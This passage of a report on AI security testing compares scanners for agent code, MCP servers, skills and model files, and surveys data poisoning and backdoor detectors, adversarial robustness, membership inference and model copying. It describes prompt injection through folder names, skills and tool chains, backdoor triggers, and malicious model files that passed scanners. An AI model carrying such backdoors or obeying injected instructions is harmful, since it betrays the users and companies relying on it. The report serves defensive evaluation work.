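The most common OpenClaw flaws would be familiar to any security engineer. Of the 446 advisories, 77 concerned ways to bypass an authorisation check, 31 concerned access to files outside a permitted folder, and 30 concerned command injection. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe flaws in this layer as "ordinary software faults". Such flaws are more dangerous in an agent because it has access to the user's files, passwords and command line.

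Standard rules miss flaws in agent code mainly because they are designed for the structure of a website, whereas an agent receives untrusted data from model replies, retrieved documents and tool results. A few of the flaws are specific to agents. For example, OpenClaw copied the name of the user's working folder into its system prompt, so text in a folder name could reach the model as an instruction.

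ClawAudit's gains came from adding rules to existing analysers, which suggests that many companies could improve their coverage without buying a new kind of product. Vendors are already adding these rules. In July 2026, GitHub announced version 2.26.0 of CodeQL, with a query for JavaScript and TypeScript that flags untrusted user input flowing into a system prompt. Semgrep, which makes the analyser of the same name, advertises 186 rules for AI software, covering exposed keys, prompt injection risks and insecure agent settings. ClawAudit tested versions of the analysers from December 2025 and February 2026, so the gap in coverage may have narrowed.

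### Scanning MCP servers

A scanner can assess an MCP server by its tool descriptions or by its code. The descriptions are easier to obtain, especially when an outside supplier keeps the code private, but they reveal little about faults in the code.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's MCP scanner on 130 servers with known code flaws and 130 without. In this test, the scanner examined descriptions and settings. It flagged 35 of the vulnerable servers and 32 of the clean ones, so it was almost as likely to flag a clean server as a vulnerable one.

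That was a hard test for a tool that couldn't see the code. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested the same scanner on servers tampered with to attack an agent, which is closer to its purpose. It caught 15.9% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 16.3% of harmless sessions, so flagging sessions at random would have worked about as well. Both papers were promoting alternatives to Cisco's tool, but they used different data and reached similar results.

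*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of scanners that read code. It ran several tools on the same 100 public MCP servers and tried to reproduce each reported flaw on an isolated machine. It confirmed 27 of Semgrep's 141 reports (19%), 70 of 191 from Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard (37%) and 124 of 150 from the paper's own SCAN-MCP (83%). Cisco's scanner, this time set to compare each tool's code with its description, made two reports, both wrong.

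SCAN-MCP uses a language model to propose flaws and fixed checks to discard the implausible ones. Removing its main filters raised the number of reports from 150 to 519, and the number that proved real from 124 to 168. The filters had therefore hidden 44 real flaws, but finding them would have meant reading 369 more reports. A company about to give a server access to its payroll might accept the extra reading, but a developer who runs the scanner after every change probably wouldn't.

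Other scanners are still useful despite SCAN-MCP's high precision. Excluding flaws that involve several tools, SCAN-MCP found 78 flaws that AI-Infra-Guard missed, AI-Infra-Guard found 43 that SCAN-MCP missed, and both found another 27. SCAN-MCP therefore found 71% of the 148 flaws, but its true recall is lower if both scanners missed any.

By a similar count, Semgrep detected 27 of the 110 flaws that it or SCAN-MCP found, or about a quarter. This is close to its recall on Agent Audit's samples and on OpenClaw. Each of the three teams had its own tool to promote, but their figures are similar across three different collections of code, so one unfair benchmark is unlikely to explain the low recall.

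A single precision figure can also hide large differences between kinds of flaw, so *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) measures its MCP scanner's precision separately for each kind, using 414 hand-labelled results. For unpinned dependencies, meaning outside software that can change version without the owner's approval, 39 of 42 reports were correct. An analyser can read directly from a settings file whether a dependency is pinned, but findings that depend on who controls a value are harder to get right.

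### Scanning skills

Many agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, scripts and settings for a particular task. The company might download one that its assistant uses to process expense claims. A malicious skill may contain a written instruction to send the claims somewhere else, but no faulty code.

*SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, August 2026) compared four skill scanners on 180 skills in which the researchers' own software had planted malicious instructions and 165 skills from Skill-Inject, an independent benchmark. It measured whether each scanner flagged anything in a skill and whether it flagged the planted instruction. Two of the scanners can run on fixed rules alone. For the rest of the comparison, all four used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 5.

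| Scanner | Own set: any flag | Own set: right flag | Skill-Inject: any flag | Skill-Inject: right flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 7% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, rules only | 41% | 25–26% | 80% | 30–32% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with model | 96% | 94% | 100% | 79% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, with model | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard, with model | 97% | 54–94% | 96% | 47–86% |
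| SkillSecurer, with model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results are given as ranges because some reports were too vague to match confidently to the planted instruction. On Skill-Inject, SkillSpector's rules flagged 80% of the skills but identified the attack in under a third. A customer who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate the product.

Adding a model made much more difference than switching between the better scanners. SkillSecurer's perfect score is partly due to how the test was set up. The instructions were planted in skills that SkillSecurer had already judged clean, and Claude Sonnet 5 was chosen partly for its results on the Skill-Inject set. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, SkillSecurer found 92% of the instructions in the first set and 97% in the second. Scanning with Sonnet cost less than ten cents per skill.

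Every skill in the table contained an attack, so the table cannot show false alarms. To check for them, the team scanned 954 popular public skills. SkillSecurer flagged 168. Three reviewers examined 100 of its findings and confirmed 84 by majority vote. Most of these were careless weaknesses rather than deliberate attacks.

A confirmed weakness may still be hard to exploit. The team attacked five of the flagged skills using agents built on six models, and 13 of the 30 attempts succeeded. Attacks on one skill failed with all six models, while attacks on another succeeded with five. A scanner that examines only the skill cannot predict whether an attack will succeed, because that depends on the model that loads the skill.

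### Flaws that span several tools

The hardest flaws to find involve several tools that are each harmless alone. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one tool that fetches news and another that synchronises the user's preferences. The news tool reads an access key and keeps it in a shared store. The preferences tool then sends the whole store, including the key, to an outside server. The model decides which tool to use and when, so neither tool's code calls the other, and a conventional analyser detects no connection between them.

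ACaM, published in November, maps everything the tools read and write, and labels each item public, internal or secret. The key starts with the label secret. When the news tool saves the key to the shared store, ACaM labels the store secret too, and can then trace a path from the store to the outside server. It works from the code and ignores the tools' descriptions, which may be wrong. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that 10% to 13% of MCP tool descriptions did not match the code.

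A language model is used for questions that code structure can't settle, such as whether a condition in the program is a permission check. Its answers cannot override anything static analysis has already established.

ACaM was tested on 14 versions of real agents with planted leaks. Each method had to recover seven facts about every leak, including the secret, the exit point and the sequence of steps between them, with a score of 1 for a complete answer. ACaM averaged 0.980, the best conventional analyser 0.342, and language models working alone scored 0.903. The language models were good at identifying the secret and the exit point, but the sequence of steps, which a developer needs to decide where to block the leak, was wrong or incomplete 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

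The team then scanned 43 unmodified agents. ACaM reported 123 critical paths, through which an attacker might run code or obtain credentials, and the team confirmed by hand that every one existed in the code. They built working exploits for ten critical or high-severity findings. Two of these exploits ran an attacker's code when the agent loaded a tampered file at start-up, before the model made any decision, so a better-behaved model would not have prevented them. Zha and colleagues also found such chains in practice, confirming 19 in nine of their 100 MCP servers. None of the 19 worked when they ran only the last tool.

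ACaM reads only Python, and it can miss a leak when a program works out a file's name while running. It also assumes that the model might next use any tool it can reach. This helps to explain its largest category of findings, 1,692 paths by which outside text could reach the model and act as an instruction. A separate verification agent confirmed each path, so outside text probably can reach the model this way. But an assistant that reads suppliers' e-mail needs such a path to do its job. Fuzzers and simulated tasks can test whether the assistant would obey what it reads, because they run it.

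## Checking model files and training sources

Scanners that check an agent's code and settings do not open the file that holds the trained model. If the company runs a model itself, such as the one that reads scanned invoices, it probably downloaded that file from a public site. The file may contain malicious code that runs when it is loaded, and the model may have learned harmful behaviour from data an attacker supplied. Tools that detect malicious code are fairly good, although their labels need careful reading. Tools that detect harmful behaviour are still mostly research projects, and they work best on the kinds of attack their developers had in mind.

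### Why loading a model can run code

Developers save many models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python follows one by one when it opens the file. Most instructions do routine work, such as creating a list and filling it with numbers. Others can import a function from any installed library, call it, or alter something already in memory. This flexibility lets a developer save almost any model in a single file, but it also lets an attacker include a call to a function that runs system commands when someone opens the file.

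Safer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF are somewhat less convenient, but they hold data in a fixed layout with no place for instructions of this kind. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out that a file containing only a model's learned numbers is incomplete, because someone must also supply the code that describes the network. If that code comes from the same untrusted source, running it carries the same risk.

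As a compromise, a restricted loader opens pickle files but refuses any function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, includes one. Such loaders also reject some harmless models. One called PickleBall failed to load 51 of the 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

A format that looks like plain data can still be dangerous if the software that loads it turns the data back into code. Digregorio and colleagues examined two such formats, one from the Keras library and one from Skops, a tool for sharing simpler models. Both describe a model in JSON, a text format that cannot itself run code. The team still found six flaws in the libraries' loading software, each of which let a malicious file run code. The maintainers have since fixed all six, but Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat Keras's "safe mode" as a security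 boundary.

### How a scanner reaches a label

Model-file scanners such as PickleScan, ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling look for malicious code before anyone loads the file. The scanner identifies the file's format and finds any pickle instructions, which may be inside a compressed archive. It identifies the functions these instructions would import or call, without running them. It compares those functions with a list and issues a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". ModelScan mainly uses a list of forbidden functions, Fickling uses a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan combines the two.

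A scanner that uses a list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function left off the list, while one that uses a list of permitted functions also flags harmless functions that aren't on it. Both check a function by its name, although the same function can be used for good or bad purposes. For example, many YOLO models, which detect objects in images, use an ordinary function to fetch a named part of a Python object. Scanners often flag these models because attackers can use that function too.

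Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, runs several scanners on the files that people upload. The scanners include PickleScan, the general antivirus program ClamAV, and services from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. The site labels each file with the most severe verdict.

Digregorio and colleagues tested this arrangement, with the site's permission, by uploading 11 files. Seven would open a command shell on the user's computer, and four were harmless. Hugging Face labelled four of the seven "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The seventh never received a final label because one scanner's check stayed in the queue. Hugging Face also labelled two of the four harmless files "Unsafe".

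Both of the dangerous files marked "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. One service reported "No issue" and another "not a model", and the site applied the "Safe" label because no scanner had found a problem. Hugging Face itself had introduced Skops in 2022.

Eleven files are far too few to estimate an error rate for the whole site, especially because the researchers built most of the dangerous ones around flaws they had just discovered. But they ran the test several weeks after those flaws became public, and they did nothing to disguise the files. Users may also rely on the labels more than they should. In the same study, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said that built-in scanners on a site would make them more comfortable loading a model.

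### DITTO

Some popular models still use pickle, although safer formats have been available for years. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories (collections of a project's files) created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 of the repositories, or 9.3%. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

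Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the popular files. It marked about a third of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe", its most serious warning. The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

DITTO, the team's own scanner, is designed to identify what a function is being used for. It lets the machine-learning library find the pickle instructions as usual, then intercepts them and simulates their effects without carrying out the risky ones. This avoids a weakness of older scanners, which sometimes look in different places from the library that will load the file. DITTO then discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which assesses whether they look like normal reconstruction or an attack.

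The team tested DITTO and three older scanners on PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models.

| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files passed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

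Fickling flagged almost every file, so its warnings were of little use. PickleScan's warnings were more useful, but its published scores imply that about three-quarters of the files it flagged were harmless.

The error rates count only the files that a scanner could process, which makes the older tools look better than they are. ModelScan's 8.4% error rate is seven malicious files passed as safe out of 83, so it must have failed to scan the other nine of the 92 malicious files. It therefore missed 16 in total, or 17%. PickleScan's perfect score also leaves out at least seven malicious files that it could not process. A company using either tool should treat a failed scan as a warning.

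The test also favours DITTO because the tool's developers built PickleBench, partly from files that had already caused trouble for the older scanners, including the 21 false alarms from Hugging Face. DITTO's results also depend on the language model inside it, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the figures in the table. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and older model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In some of the false alarms, the language model explained why a file was harmless and then called it malicious.

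Using a language model also exposes the scanner to prompt injection, since an attacker can write text in the file for the model to read. DITTO resisted the attempt that Qin and colleagues describe, but they call their tests preliminary. They recommend checking doubtful verdicts against the list of operations DITTO extracts, which doesn't depend on the language model's verdict.

Malicious files are much rarer on a public site than in PickleBench. If one file in a thousand were malicious, a scanner with DITTO's error rates would raise about seven false alarms for every attack it caught. A company that downloads a few models a year could easily check any flagged files by hand. Choosing a Safetensors version from a trusted publisher, where one exists, is simpler still.

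### Behaviour learned from poisoned data

A file can pass all of these scans and still contain a dangerous model. The scanners look for executable code, but a model's learned behaviour is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise states that ordinary security tools can address malware in a model file but not model poisoning.

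Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase, is present. For example, an invoice reader with a backdoor might read every invoice correctly but report a different bank account when an invoice contains a phrase the attacker chose. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this unless they happened to include the phrase.

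Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model of any size they tested to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were too few. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only about one token in 620,000 of their training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

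The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. The team taught a model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A company that fine-tunes a model on its old correspondence therefore can't assume that a large archive will protect it from a few hundred planted letters.

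These experiments do not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated ones may need more examples. Developers also give a model much more training before release, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive it. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Still, the results show that the percentage of clean documents is a poor measure of safety, so a data supplier's assurance that 99.99% of its documents are clean would mean very little.

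### How well backdoor detectors work

Detecting a backdoor is fairly easy for someone who already knows its trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a research programme by the US intelligence agencies, describes a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. After training on inputs with and without the trigger, it averaged 0.935 at recognising when a backdoor was active, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A company that has just downloaded a model has no such examples to train on.

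Without them, the programme's teams relied on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but it became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but much slower. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem because there are so many possible triggers.

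In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe a way to shorten the search for triggers. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 samples of its output. It picks out recurring fragments and tests which ones disturb the model's internal activity as a trigger does. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and measures whether the answers change.

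The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. The last step used a different measure for each kind of backdoor. To detect insecure code, for example, the team ran CodeQL on the programs the model wrote. The scanner therefore works without advance knowledge of the trigger, but someone has to decide which kinds of bad behaviour to measure.

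Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that trigger fixed responses and may miss others. The scanner also needs the model file, so a customer who rents a model over the internet cannot use it.

Later work suggests that backdoors without a trigger phrase are a serious gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner rather than the whole tool, but a scanner that depends on leaked examples would have had almost no examples to use.

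*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poisoning in which the task itself is the trigger. A poisoned model might recommend the same hotel whenever an employee asks it to plan a trip, and otherwise behave normally. Scanners that try to reconstruct a trigger phrase do not directly apply, because the model has no such phrase.

The team's own method runs the fine-tuned model and the original on 141 kinds of task and picks the three where their predictions differ most. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's behaviour, so the method then searches the answers for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's output and never appear in the original's. It reports poisoning if at least 60% of the answers to one task contain the same new wording. Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models and report few false alarms on clean ones. Detection depended on how strongly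 the poisoning had taken hold, so an attacker who influenced only one answer in five would probably escape notice. The method also assumes that the poisoned task is among the 141.

Another approach examines how fine-tuning changed the model's weights. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoor in the paper's tests, though identifying the trigger remained difficult. At first it also flagged two of six clean models because their developer had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. A correction removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor in that test. But a company seldom knows how someone else trained a model, and a detector tuned to one training recipe could raise false alarms on models trained with another. For one of the three model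 families tested, the alarm threshold was based on a single clean model.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor from a model with confidence that nothing remains, so the sensible response to finding one is usually to discard the model. They recommend combining detection with checks on where data and models come from, and with monitoring once a model is in use. They also admit that no single organisation can fully vet the public datasets used to train modern models.

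A company has much more control over its own fine-tuning than over a finished model it downloads. It can record who supplied each document and limit how many come from any one outsider. It can also keep the original model and the training set, so that it can later compare the original with the fine-tuned version and retrain if it finds a problem. With a downloaded model, it often has neither the training data nor a clean version for comparison.

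## Testing for altered inputs, leaked training data and copied models

A model can be vulnerable to altered inputs, leaks of its training data and copying even if nobody has tampered with its file or training data. Most of the tools that test for these problems were written for classifiers, which are models that pick an answer from a fixed list, such as "fraud" or "not fraud". Companies still use classifiers to sort images, stop card fraud and detect malware. Prompt scanners are little help in testing them, because classifiers have no instructions to override.

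### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gives a wrong answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) formally defines *x′* as an adversarial example of an input *x* when *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε* and the model misclassifies *x′*, where *D* is a measure of distance and *ε* is the limit. Without a limit, the change might alter the correct answer too. For example, if someone paints a new total on an invoice and the model reads the new total, the model has made no mistake.

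Image tests usually limit how much each pixel can change, which is called an L∞ limit. A common limit is 8/255. Image files commonly store colours as levels from 0 to 255, so this allows each level to move by at most 8, which is hard to see. An L2 limit restricts the combined size of all the changes, so an attack can change a few pixels a lot if it barely changes the others.

Limits of this kind don't suit some models. Carlini and colleagues point out that malware need not resemble the original program, as long as it still does its damage and evades the detector. A card thief can choose how much to spend but can't change how long the account has been open. A team testing a malware or fraud model therefore has to work out what an attacker could change.

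Carlini and colleagues accept that pixel limits are a poor match for real threats. But they argue that a model that fails tests using these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, though a model that passes may still fail under those conditions.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly however an attacker changes them within the limit:

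robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[*f*(*x′*) = *y*ᵢ for every *x′* with *D*(*x*ᵢ, *x′*) ≤ *ε*]

The bracket is 1 if the model *f* gives the right answer *y*ᵢ for every permitted version of input *i*, and 0 otherwise.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example in which a model classified 46 of 50 images correctly (92%) before any attack. A simple attack reduced this to 29 (58%). A stronger one fooled the model on 19 of the original 46, leaving 27, and another fooled it on one more, leaving 26 (52%).

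The model's true robust accuracy on these images could be lower still. Attacks give only an upper bound, because a model that withstands one attack on an image may fail under another. Nobody can try every permitted change. The images in this example have 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 levels, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single image.

A defence can also make attacks fail without making the model safer. Many attacks use the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. Some defences disrupt the gradients but leave the adversarial examples in place for a different attack to find, a problem called gradient masking. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check in which the tester builds a version of the defence that is certain to have adversarial examples and runs the same attack on it. If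 the attack finds none, it was too weak to support any claim about the original.

AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, combines four attacks that need no tuning, which made weak testing less common. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack lowered the scores of all but one of more than 50 published defences, often by over 10 percentage points. RobustBench ranks models by their results under AutoAttack and any stronger reported attack. The RobustBench figures below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with changes to each image limited to 8/255.

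| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, largest version (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The ordinary model is the most accurate of the five when it isn't under attack, but it gets every image wrong when it is attacked. MeanSparse would rank first if AutoAttack were the only test, but a stronger attack moved it to second. Four other published defences on the list score below 2%.

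Some models come with a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter certain answers, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One model on the list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which is too few for most purposes.

### What robustness costs

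Most of the robust models get their scores from adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data. This usually makes a model less accurate on normal inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of exactly the same design, where published scores existed for these, depending on the images and the limit. The average difference was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The most robust ImageNet model classified 78.8% of unaltered photographs correctly and 62.1% under attack.

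These accuracy losses are approximate, because the ordinary scores came from models other teams trained in different ways. They may also be out of date, since the newest robust model in the comparison is from 2024. But even a 4-point loss would mean 400 more errors in every 10,000 invoices. A company that seldom faces attacks might reasonably prefer the ordinary model and have a person check large payments.

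Robustness to one kind of change may not extend to others. When Croce and colleagues tested models on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog, the ordinary model scored 74.4% and three robust ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog was an unusually bad case, since adversarial training helped on average across many kinds of image damage. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little unless it includes the kind of change and the limit on its size.

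### Altered text

An attack on a text classifier, such as a spam filter, has to preserve the text's meaning, which is much harder to measure than a change in colour. TextAttack, an open-source toolkit, builds each attack from a goal, a set of constraints, a way of changing the text and a search method. For example, it might replace words in a favourable film review with synonyms until the classifier labels the review negative.

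The toolkit's developers examined two leading synonym attacks and found that the altered text often had a different meaning and that the changes introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases. When they tightened the constraints to match human judgement, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. They therefore warn TextAttack users to be "EXTREMELY mindful" of the quality of altered text. Invalid attacks make a model look less safe than it is, the opposite of the error that weak attacks cause, so testers should read a sample of the successful attacks before they report a rate.

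### Which toolkits are still maintained

| Tool | Main use | State of maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Altered inputs, poisoning, privacy and copying | Maintained, but slowly |
| CleverHans | Altered inputs | Apparently dormant |
| Counterfit | Running attacks from other toolkits | Unclear, possibly dormant |
| TextAttack | Altered text | Maintained, with a release in August 2026 |
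| AutoAttack | Standard measurement of robust accuracy | In use through RobustBench |
| RobustBench | Ranking and downloading robust models | Available, but no entries after 2024 |

ART has the widest scope. IBM started the project and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page. ART's latest version in June 2026 was 1.20.1, dated July 2025 in pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* entry. OpenTrain recorded a change to the code in December 2025.

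ART has also had the kind of flaw that model-file scanners look for. NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. In versions up to 1.20.1, the component opens model files without PyTorch's restricted loader, so a malicious file could run code on the machine testing it. The flaw affects only that component, but it is a good reason to test unfamiliar models on an isolated machine.

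CleverHans, one of the early libraries in this field, had gone almost two years without a code change when Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans* entry appeared. Microsoft's *Counterfit* lets users run several toolkits with one set of commands and includes a sample credit-fraud model to practise on. Its installation guide still uses Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security fixes in October 2024.

RobustBench describes its leaderboard as actively maintained, but Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* entry from September 2025 dates the last code change to March 2025. AutoAttack's leaderboard has closed in favour of RobustBench's.

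An old library can still run a valid test, because a 2019 attack that fools a model today is evidence of a weakness. A failed attack is harder to interpret. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, some of which have bugs or are weaker than the originals. A faulty attack finds fewer adversarial examples, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

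### Was this record in the training data?

A membership inference test measures how well an attacker could tell whether a particular record was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, anyone who can show that a colleague's record was in the training data learns the colleague's diagnosis.

The test works because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017) established the usual approach. The team used data they had chosen themselves to train "shadow" models that imitate the target, then learned from these how a model's answers differ between members of its training set and other records. To measure the leak, a tester needs records already known to be members or non-members.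 The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members.

Early studies often reported an attack's average accuracy, which can hide a severe leak. Suppose a tester has records from 10,000 people whose data trained the model (members) and 10,000 whose data did not. Against Model A, the attack identifies 100 members with certainty but learns nothing about the other 19,900 people, so it guesses and gets half of them right. Its accuracy is 10,050 out of 20,000, or 50.25%, which looks like chance. Model B leaks a little about everybody, and the attack is right 52% of the time, so average accuracy rates Model B as the worse leak.

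The tester then makes the attack stricter, so that it wrongly names only 0.1% of non-members, or ten people.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50.25% | 52% |
| Non-members wrongly named | 10 | 10 |
| Members correctly named | About 110 | About 14 |
| True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 1.1% | 0.14% |

(Model B's figures assume that the attack's scores for members and non-members follow two bell curves of equal width, about a tenth of a standard deviation apart.)

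Model B looks worse on average accuracy, but an attacker could make a reliable list of names only from Model A. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) therefore argued for reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Measuring this takes a lot of data, because with only 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a single mistake.

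The two groups must also be alike. If the members are letters from 2024 and the non-members are letters from 2026, an attack can score well just by separating the letters by date. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence can avoid this by setting aside a random sample of letters before training. A customer who rents a model usually can't, because the provider seldom reveals what was in the training data.

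Large language models are harder to test because shadow models are so expensive to train. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained shadow models to attack language models with up to a billion weights. Their attack beat guessing, but in practical settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score averages performance over all thresholds, so a few records could be badly exposed even when it is modest.

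### Memorised text

Extraction tests measure whether a model will reproduce its training data. If testers have the training text, they can give the model the start of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. Otherwise, they can generate many samples and look for matches in any sources they can search. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,800 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that seemed likely to contain memorised text, and confirmed that 604 did. Some included people's names and contact details.

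Memorisation varies greatly from one text to another. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that even the largest models tested had not memorised most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost completely. An average over all the books would have hidden this. Similarly, if a model repeats only 20 of a company's 100,000 letters, the rate is 0.02%, but the company needs to know whether those 20 contain bank details.

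Companies that train their own models can also plant a secret and measure how well the model remembers it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding a random number to the training data, then ranking all the possible numbers by how likely the model considers each one. The result is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the planted number)

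A six-digit number has a million possible values. The planted number's exposure is 19.9 if it ranks first and 1 if it ranks in the middle. The test can detect memorisation even if the model never writes the number, whereas the leakage probes in prompt scanners examine only what the model writes.

### Copying a model through its answers

A model extraction test measures how closely someone could copy a model by sending it inputs and training another model on its answers. ART and Counterfit both include methods for this. The main results are the number of inputs sent, the copy's accuracy, and how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs.

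A copied model's accuracy can differ considerably from how often it agrees with the original. Suppose a fraud model is right 90% of the time and its copy 88%. If they make mostly the same mistakes, they could agree on 98% of transactions, but if their mistakes never overlap, they agree on only 78%. A competitor who wants a free fraud detector cares most about accuracy, while a fraudster cares more about agreement, because a close copy can be used to find out in private which transactions the original would miss.

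The number of questions needed to copy a model depends on the type of model and how much its answers reveal. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that simple models can be copied with very few. Logistic regression, a common method for scoring fraud, gives each of *d* input fields a weight and adds a constant, so it has *d* + 1 unknown numbers. If the model returns exact probabilities, each answer supplies one equation, so copying a model with 20 fields takes only 21 well-chosen questions. Copying is slower if the model returns only "fraud" or "not fraud", and neural networks generally require far more questions.

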